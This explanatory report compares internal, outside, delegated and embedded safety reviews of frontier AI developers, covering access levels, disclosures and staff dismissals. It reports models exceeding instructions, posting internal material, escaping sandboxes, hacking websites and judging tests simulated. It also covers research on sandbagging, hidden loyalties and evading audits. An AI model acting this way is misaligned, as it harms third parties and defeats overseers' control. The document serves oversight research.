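# Placing AI safety review inside or outside the developing organization

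## What a safety review of an AI developer is and where reviewers can sit

A safety review of an AI developer examines whether the company's models, and the way it builds and uses them, could cause serious harm. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, review their own work, and many also let outside organizations run tests. Regulators have begun to ask for outside review too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites, among other rules, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The reviewer can be an employee of the company, an outsider who tests from a distance, or an outsider who works inside the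 company. The choice affects what the review can find and who learns the results.

Claude Mythos 5.2 is a recent example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it on November 9, 2026, with the announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Before the release, on September 23, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, recorded its view of a saved copy of the model. METR's staff accessed this copy through an API, an interface that lets people send requests to a model without holding the model itself. Anthropic also answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for an interview. On this basis, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable results. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved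 the final text. For a fuller picture, METR refers readers to a later assessment of the same saved copy, based on "much more internal information".

Three kinds of reviewer could have judged that copy in September. An Anthropic employee could have read the training records, asked the engineers what worried them and watched colleagues use the model, but Anthropic sets that employee's salary and decides which findings leave the company. A METR researcher working from METR's office could have run tests and asked questions, but otherwise would have known only what Anthropic chose to share. A METR researcher with a desk at Anthropic could have seen much of what the employee saw while still being paid by METR.

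### How developers build a frontier model

Developers start with pretraining, in which a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material and gradually learns their patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

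Post-training then shapes how the base model behaves, using fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well and penalizes those that score badly. The score can reflect the preferences of human raters or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers alternate between these methods and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other software to make a product. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, content filters and web access.

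Developers save copies of a model as it changes during training. These copies are generally called checkpoints, though Anthropic calls them snapshots. In its system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, Anthropic says it evaluates several snapshots and bases its final judgment on the release candidates and on the trend during training. It also tests a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Readers of a review need to know which copy the reviewer had, because conclusions about an early checkpoint may not hold for the released model. A review of the final version, however, comes too late to prevent problems with earlier ones.

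Earlier versions of a model can cause trouble because a company's own staff often use a model before anyone else does, which is called internal deployment. Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24, 2026, more than a month before it published the system card. Because the model's abilities had jumped, the company first held it back for 24 hours while specialists in model behavior, model internals and security ran about a dozen quick assessments, which it passed. Anthropic's staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation, and it ended every similar evaluation that anyone was running. In another, it posted internal material on a public web page against the wishes of the employee it was working for. Anthropic acknowledged that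 it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them, partly because its automated tests do not imitate long sessions on networked computers well. Outsiders know even less, and the *International AI Safety Report* singles out internally deployed systems as an area where public knowledge is especially limited.

### What a review examines and what it is for

A safety review can examine the model itself, including what it can do, such as finding security holes in software, and what it tends to do, such as hiding a mistake. It can also examine the safeguards around the model. Filters block dangerous requests. Monitors scan the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, for signs of misbehavior. Sandboxes are sealed-off computing environments meant to contain a model during tests. A review can also cover the organization's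 practices, such as who reads the monitors' alarms and how quickly, who may approve a release, and whether staff follow the published safety policy.

Testing a model alone can mislead reviewers about its risk. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one whose behavior came closest to what the company intended, but judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them. The company compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on harder climbs. Because the model was reliable, Anthropic's staff trusted it with more and checked on it less often, so a rare failure could do more damage. A test of the model in isolation cannot show how closely people supervise it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally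 that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a reviewer who treats one part as the whole commits an "abstraction error".

People also want reviews for different reasons. An engineer wants to find and fix faults, and a private message is enough for that. An executive needs the findings before deciding whether to release a model or let staff use it. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, collect comments from colleagues and pass the material to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final judgment on how a new model changes the company's assessment of risk.

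The public, customers, insurers and legislators want assurance that the company's claims are true. Who the reviewer is matters a great deal for this purpose, because readers have to believe that the reviewer would have published a bad result. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information is not enough on its own, since many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They add that companies "grading their own homework" have a checkered record in other industries. Developers accept at least part of this argument. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists validating safety claims, protecting against blind spots and increasing transparency as reasons for inviting outsiders in.

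### Where the reviewer works and to whom the reviewer answers

The terms "internal" and "external" review often combine two questions, where reviewers work and whom they report to. Where they work largely determines what they see. The people they report to set their pay and tasks and decide whether they keep their jobs. A reviewer can work inside a company but report to people outside it.

Where reviewers work matters mainly because it affects their access. Charnock and colleagues use the term "employee-like access" for access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of the developer's own risk-assessment staff. They say an evaluator could in theory have this access from home, as a remote employee does, but they favor on-site work because evaluators there absorb more context, get answers faster and can use sensitive systems under tighter security than an internet connection allows.

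Reviewers can sit in four positions, depending on where they work and whom they report to. An internal safety team works for the developer. An outside reviewer works for another organization, on that organization's premises. A delegated reviewer is an employee of the reviewed company whom a regulator authorizes to make findings on the regulator's behalf, as the US aviation regulator does with Boeing engineers. An embedded evaluator also works inside the company, but an outside body pays and directs the work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which six staff from Apollo, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, work within OpenAI for four months.

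| Position | Place of work | Employer | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Inside the developer | The developer | The developer's management |
| Outside reviewer | The reviewer's own premises | An outside body | The outside body |
| Delegated reviewer | Inside the reviewed company | The reviewed company | Company management on pay and career, the regulator on findings |
| Embedded evaluator | Inside the developer | An outside body | The outside body |

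A delegated reviewer and an embedded evaluator could share an office and read the same files, so asking only whether a reviewer is "inside" misses a difference in whom they report to. If either found something that would delay a product, the delegated reviewer would have to tell a manager who also controls promotions, while the embedded evaluator would report to an employer with no product to sell.

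The basic trade-off is between access to information and freedom to report findings. Apollo Research, which argues for third-party assessment of training runs, concedes that developers have substantially more context on their own runs than an outsider could feasibly build up. It responds that an independent reviewer can study the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets. But readers must then trust the reviewer, because they cannot check the evidence.

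Confidentiality accounts for much of this tension. The more access reviewers have, the more trade secrets they learn and the more protection the developer wants. Charnock and colleagues discuss nondisclosure agreements, redactions in public reports and waiting periods before an evaluator may join a competitor. Each of these makes a developer more willing to open its systems. But nondisclosure agreements and redactions also limit what the public can learn, and a developer could use them to hide embarrassing findings as well as trade secrets.

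An outside reviewer may still lack full control over what is published, or depend on the developer for evidence. METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2 from outside and took no payment, but Anthropic could edit the summary, which appeared in Anthropic's own system card. For the previous model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible, but used its own tests only as a complement. Most of its facts about the new model came from Anthropic, through scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR made its own judgment, relying primarily on this information and on background knowledge of earlier models.

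### History: outside testing from 2023 to 2026

In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release. In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a blog about the safety practices of AI companies, disputed the common belief that METR had a standing arrangement with developers. It found no sign that METR had received special access since those two evaluations. From public information, it could identify only one recent case of a developer giving evaluators access before release. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with outside groups that apparently included the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. The evaluators received the models with safety training in place and could not fine-tune them, so failing to draw out a dangerous ability was only weak evidence about what someone could do after removing the safety training.

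Developers did arrange outside red-teaming in this period, and the leading American ones had promised it in voluntary commitments to the White House. AI Lab Watch warned against treating red-teaming as a substitute for model evaluations. In red-teaming, several experts, such as bioengineers, generally each spent about ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behavior however they liked. In a model evaluation, a specialist team ran standardized tests that it had spent something like 10,000 hours developing. One explanation for the scarcity of such evaluations was the work they required of developers. Anthropic said that its work with METR had required "significant science and engineering support on our end", though AI Lab Watch could not see why sharing API access should be so hard.

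Access had widened somewhat by 2025. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Outside bodies also began to review risk reports, in which developers argue how large the risks from their models are. METR, for example, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. But in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers that shared more did so under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

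In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outsiders had already started to work inside AI companies before the incident. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks probing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. After the incident, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

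## Safety teams employed by the developer

When embedded evaluators arrived in 2026, the companies they joined were already reviewing their own safety. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employees do the core safety work, and management decides when to involve outsiders. Charnock and colleagues quote each company's safety framework on external evaluation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with third parties "when available and feasible". Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, external evaluations inform risk assessments "as appropriate". Some developers have no separate safety team. Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls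 this position "bonkers" in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### From a training run to a release decision

Internal reviewers work from the developer's own records. When OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to host outside assessors, it offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with the researchers and engineers responsible. OpenAI's own safety staff use these resources every day.

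A safety team's work depends on the stage a model has reached. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI describes containing models in sandboxes during research, testing their alignment and watching their behavior closely during internal deployment, and guarding against misuse and misalignment at scale during external deployment.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal to work towards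 and concedes that it will struggle to match the rigor of older industries because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

Legal duties cover only part of this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets Californian and European rules. It applies to released models, and to internally deployed models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around its oversight. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its practice, including internal steps that go beyond the law. Much of the review of a model that only employees use therefore follows rules that the company wrote and can change.

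The people who read the team's conclusions are also mostly insiders. OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, former employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni also list the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council as bodies responsible for safety oversight. Charnock and colleagues rank the Safety and Security Committee equally with the board as a place to take serious unresolved concerns.

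Management can also reorganize the team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had handed the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and included OpenAI's denial that it had disbanded the team. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led it. Even by that account, the public learned from a disputed news report that the team had lost its leader.

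### How Anthropic argues that its risk is low

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer rules on each new model, and the company publishes a broader risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February, and a 186-page successor followed in August.

The August report contains an unusually explicit internal argument about misalignment, which Mowshowitz goes through claim by claim. Anthropic's staff divide the risk into three parts. One is misalignment they already know about. Another is severe misalignment they have missed that shows up across a broad range of inputs, and the last is severe misalignment they have missed that appears only in particular contexts. For each part, they multiply three quantities:

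risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

Anthropic argues that current models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, so severe misalignment across many situations would probably have come to light. It considers misalignment confined to particular contexts less certain to surface, but expects safeguards to catch most of its effects. It estimates the total risk as "very low" and raises this to "low" to allow for uncertainty.

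Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but points out that it is true by definition and helps only if someone can estimate the terms. He thinks Anthropic is probably right about covert ability for now, but is skeptical of its evidence, which is that models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and concealed action. A model with strong covert abilities might also hide them in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert ability were wrong.

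Mowshowitz disagrees with two of those other claims. Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that safeguards would limit the harm from severe, widespread misalignment that its staff had missed, but he replies that a company is unlikely to have guarded against something it failed to detect. Anthropic also treats its threat modeling, which lists eight routes to catastrophe, as sufficient. He finds the list useful and necessary, but thinks addressing eight foreseen dangers gives little assurance about unforeseen ones. He also finds several of the supporting claims hard to evaluate as an outsider. Anthropic's staff can check them against the underlying records, but they work for the company whose risk they are estimating.

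Anthropic has tried to deal with this by having a second internal group criticize the first. For a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic (2025) asked its Alignment Stress-Testing Team for an internal review and METR for an external one, and published both. It let both groups read the passages it had removed from the public version and asked them to comment on the removals. The report's writers largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. Anthropic said that more time and discussion might have settled some of the disagreements, but it preferred to publish without waiting for consensus.

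This is a real check, since a team of employees made its criticism public. It was also an easy case, because Opus 4 had not crossed the capability threshold for which Anthropic was developing such reports, so no launch depended on the outcome. By February 2026, Anthropic was writing a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 under its policy, and it let the Stress-Testing Team, its technical staff more broadly and some outside reviewers read the removed passages.

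Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not requested one for the August report, though METR did review two sections, and thinks it should next time.

### What insiders can see and fix

The August report covers a model that only Anthropic's staff will use, which the company calls Model 2. On Anthropic's test of how far a model can substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Outsiders can examine such a model only if Anthropic chooses to share it.

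Insiders can also trace a fault to its cause and fix it. According to Webull, a bug in the training data led Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviors that Anthropic had meant it to learn to flag. Anthropic said it caught and fixed the problem during training. A reviewer with only the finished model might have noticed the behavior, but could not have found the bug or corrected the data during training.

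Another of Anthropic's disclosures concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of misbehavior, so developers try not to score it in training, in case the model learns to write reasoning that merely looks good. Anthropic found that the reasoning had leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and introduced controls meant to bring this below 0.1%. Estimating that figure required the training records. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, one of the three former employees, investigated why the chain of thought in the company's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, another question that testing a finished model would not answer.

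Developers can also pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI used the time to harden and attack-test its research environments and to extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. A safety team inside the company can argue for a pause directly to the people running the training, before the model is finished.

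Much of what the public knows about failures inside Anthropic comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz was at first skeptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind after reading one that revealed alarming things the company had no obligation to disclose. He adds the condition that Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot check from the company's own reports.

### What internal teams missed

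The clearest failure at Anthropic came to light in July 2026. Mowshowitz reports that its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic's staff did not notice until they went back through old transcripts. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Greg Casar, the company began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter also gives Anthropic's account at that point, which was that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. In one case, Anthropic's own transcripts showed Mythos 5 reasoning that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and then concluding that it was in a simulation.

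In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan picked out. The review found the same four incidents.

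No outside reviewer working through an API could have run a search like that. But Anthropic's staff had held these records all along. They searched them only after another company's disclosure, and they discovered what they had overlooked only because of what an outside reviewer needed.

In a second, longer failure, from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and that there were about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the company's reviewers received no alarms, just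 as they would have if the traffic had been safe.

Some failures were smaller and concerned the quality of the reviewing itself. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear but several arguments weak. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought the results might have been weakened because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. It also listed misaligned behaviors that the assessment had missed, all of low severity.

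In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which used a staff survey on internal model use as evidence about whether AI was speeding up research. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended a larger sample and finer-grained answer options. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. A colleague could have caught the miscount by checking the spreadsheet, but the gap in the argument is harder to catch from inside because a colleague may share the assumption behind it.

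The company also sets the standard its own team applies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk evaluation as judging a risk against criteria that an organization has set in advance. In the August report, Anthropic changed the wording of its risk thresholds. For novel biological weapons, it now considers only whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise, and Mowshowitz worries that this leaves out other routes to the same harm. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would find a way to adjust the threshold. He also expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model that crossed no threshold, and he thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have seemed good so far. On this view, the public relies more on the judgment of the companies' management than on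 the written rules.

### The OpenAI dismissals of autumn 2026

An employee who finds something worrying can tell a manager, an internal committee or someone outside the organization. A dispute at OpenAI showed how uncertain it can be to go outside, even for staff whose work requires it.

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the Journal's account that they had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's safety case program.

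OpenAI gave only general reasons for firing the three researchers. It first said they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). It later told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its information policies, but it gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. On October 9 it called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

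The three researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, published on October 8, and in posts of their own. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, the researchers call the investigation unprecedented, say internal policies were still taking shape during it, and maintain that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

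Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He says he checked in with his managers, coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

By Wang's account, OpenAI cited a different reason in her case, that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported the mistake within minutes of clicking on a sensitive message. All three deny leaking material to The Information, which had published an article on September 1 about the Astra model's design.

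Outsiders cannot tell which version is right. OpenAI may have evidence of violations that it cannot publish without exposing the information involved, or it may have used loose rules to remove people whose outside contacts had become inconvenient. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company has repeatedly denied punishing anyone for speaking out. OpenAI could clarify, without revealing secrets, whether clear rules on working with outside evaluators existed when Korbak was working with METR. The company refers to clear policies, while the researchers describe policies still being developed and ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

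OpenAI fired METR's main technical contact, and his remaining colleagues do not know what, if anything, he did wrong. That uncertainty may matter more to them than the verdict on his conduct. For an engineer deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question, the cautious choice is to say less. The evaluator can then miss what an employee would have mentioned in passing, even if it has every file it asked for.

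The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. The work with METR continued, and METR was among the four organizations with which OpenAI signed agreements in November. But Mowshowitz judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on September 12. Under the terms Apollo Research has described, its evaluators may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee can therefore alert an embedded evaluator to a problem, but the public may never learn of it.

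## Outside reviewers and how much they are shown

The developer decides what an outside reviewer gets to see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides that decision into access to the model, information about it, and time to work.

### Levels of access to a model

The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access by how much of a model's inner workings a reviewer can reach.

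Some reviewers get no access before release and test the same product customers use, so the public already has the model by the time they find any dangers. Filters and refusals hide much of what the underlying model can do, and request limits may leave reviewers with too few results for reliable statistics.

With black-box access, a reviewer can send prompts to an unreleased model and read its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because it produces concrete evidence about the specific system and requires no knowledge of how the system works inside. A reviewer who gets a model to explain how to break into a server has shown that it can. Failing to get an explanation is much weaker evidence that it can't, because reviewers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and a cleverer one might have worked.

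A developer can also let the reviewer read the model's chain of thought. This helps the reviewer tell whether the model failed a task because it could not do it or because it refused or made little effort. It can also expose dangerous reasoning behind a harmless answer. But the chain of thought may not include everything that matters, especially if the model's reasoning was scored during training.

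Developers can also extend black-box access by giving reviewers a version of the model without safety training or with its filters switched off. Reviewers can then estimate the upper limit of a dangerous ability, and compare this version with the protected one to estimate how much the safeguards help. They still can't detect abilities that no prompt brings out.

Grey-box access gives a reviewer limited information from inside the model or limited power to change it. For example, the reviewer may see the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it produced, which gives more precise estimates from fewer runs. Fine-tuning goes further, since the reviewer trains the model on new examples to look for abilities the developer has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety training. According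 to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), people can easily undo even defenses designed to resist such changes. Fine-tuning therefore shows what someone with a stolen copy of the model could do, but not how the unmodified model will behave in ordinary use.

White-box access lets a reviewer inspect everything in the model, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the values it computes as it runs). The reviewer can also compute gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output, and use them to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail.

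Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. A reviewer who can only prompt the model can collect examples in which it treats conservatives and liberals alike. With white-box access, the reviewer can check whether the model internally represents the user's politics at all. If it does not, the reviewer has much stronger evidence that the model will not pander on that basis. Such methods are still imperfect, and a reviewer cannot learn from the weights why the developer trained the model as it did.

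For that, reviewers need what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning documents, data and code about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model. Charnock and colleagues sort this information into four kinds, each at three depths:

| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded sources and the hazardous topics included | Share of hazardous material and how much got past the filters | Full breakdown of the datasets and controlled searches of them |
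| Deployment | The model's standing instructions and its permissions | Settings for connected tools and data | Design of the software that turns the model into an agent |
| Internal tests | Statements about the results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards and known weaknesses | Thresholds and error rates of the filters | Direct access to the filters and the data behind them |

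A reviewer with minimal access has to accept the company's statement that its tests found nothing alarming, while a reviewer with full transcripts can check whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly run test.

### How much prompt-only testing misses

When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading models were mostly black-box, which they compared to evaluating software without reading or modifying its source code. A reviewer who can only prompt a model cannot examine it separately from the filters around it, and can rarely tell what caused a failure. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The paper concludes that audits should disclose what access the auditors had, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access. By contrast, when Google lobbied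 on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

Researchers have since tested the argument by planting a hidden behavior in a model and asking auditors to find it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five prompt-based techniques on models trained to be secretly loyal to a particular party, giving the auditor one of four levels of advance knowledge. The techniques detected the loyalty 0% of the time at three of those levels, even when the auditor knew what condition triggered it. Detection rose modestly once the auditor knew whom the model served, which a reviewer would rarely know in practice.

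Access to a model's internals does not guarantee success either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, some trained to underperform, and another team tried to identify those. Using transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' internals, the second team classified one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it got two right, still worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every model that was hiding its ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was more useful for restoring performance than for detecting sandbagging. One team of auditors and five models are too few to establish a general detection rate. The first team also deliberately trained the underperforming models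 to deceive, which may make them harder to catch than models that learn to underperform by accident.

*AuditBench* (2026) shows that deeper access does not always produce better results. In its tests, AI agents searched altered versions of a single model for hidden behaviors, and they did best overall with well-designed tools that only prompted the model. Tools that read the model's internals helped on some targets, but their raw output was too long and noisy for the agents to use directly. The researchers had planted the behaviors through narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than problems that emerge more diffusely.

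*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) measured how far more data or computing power can make up for shallow access. The answer depended on what the auditor wanted to know. To estimate how differently a simple model treats two groups of people, the auditor mainly needed more queries, and seeing inside the model helped little. That makes sense because the quantity being estimated is a difference between average outputs.

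The result was very different when the researchers simulated a dishonest developer that swapped the model's answer for its answer to another input. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the final answers scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries it made, and the score improved only as the auditor saw more of the model's internals. The models were small, but the finding suggests an outside reviewer may need deeper access most when the company is least trustworthy.

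The third task was detecting lies by large language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internal layers, the auditor scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98. Access to more layers added almost nothing. But these scores applied only to the kind of lie the detector had trained on. Even with full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds, and extra data tended to make this slightly worse. A company that refuses to open a whole model could therefore give reviewers most of the benefit by sharing one layer, but reviewers shouldn't expect the resulting detector to catch unfamiliar kinds of deception.

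### What reviewers received in 2025 and 2026

The European code of practice treats at least 20 business days of access as appropriate for most model evaluations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that companies often gave outsiders far less. Some gave no access before release, and others gave less than a week. Some allowed 20 business days or more in principle, but no frontier company appeared to have gone beyond 20. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later in 2026, METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1.

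Evaluators given three weeks or less mostly have to run tests they already have. They can find obvious weaknesses, but usually have no time to design new tests, build the software a model needs to perform at its best, or repeat failed runs. Longer windows take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the findings no longer apply to the version customers get.

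Access to models was also shallow. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. Some companies had offered parts of grey-box access, such as fine-tuning on custom data. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of known vulnerabilities for testing their safeguards. No company appeared to have given evaluators more information about its training data than the minimal level in the table.

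The broadest outside review so far is the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and examine non-public evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. The companies could not veto the report, but METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

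Outside reviewers' access could be narrow even after a serious incident. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, evaluators who can see output probabilities can get statistically firm results in less time. But a large set of documents is of little use to an evaluator who has five days to read it. Charnock and colleagues also argue that a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers, would be very hard to find through prompts, even for an evaluator who had the entire training dataset.

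### Security costs and remote access

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. A reviewer who tests safety filters learns how to get around them, and the reviewer's notes would be useful to an attacker. Evaluators who work with several companies might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Deeper access also takes up staff time.

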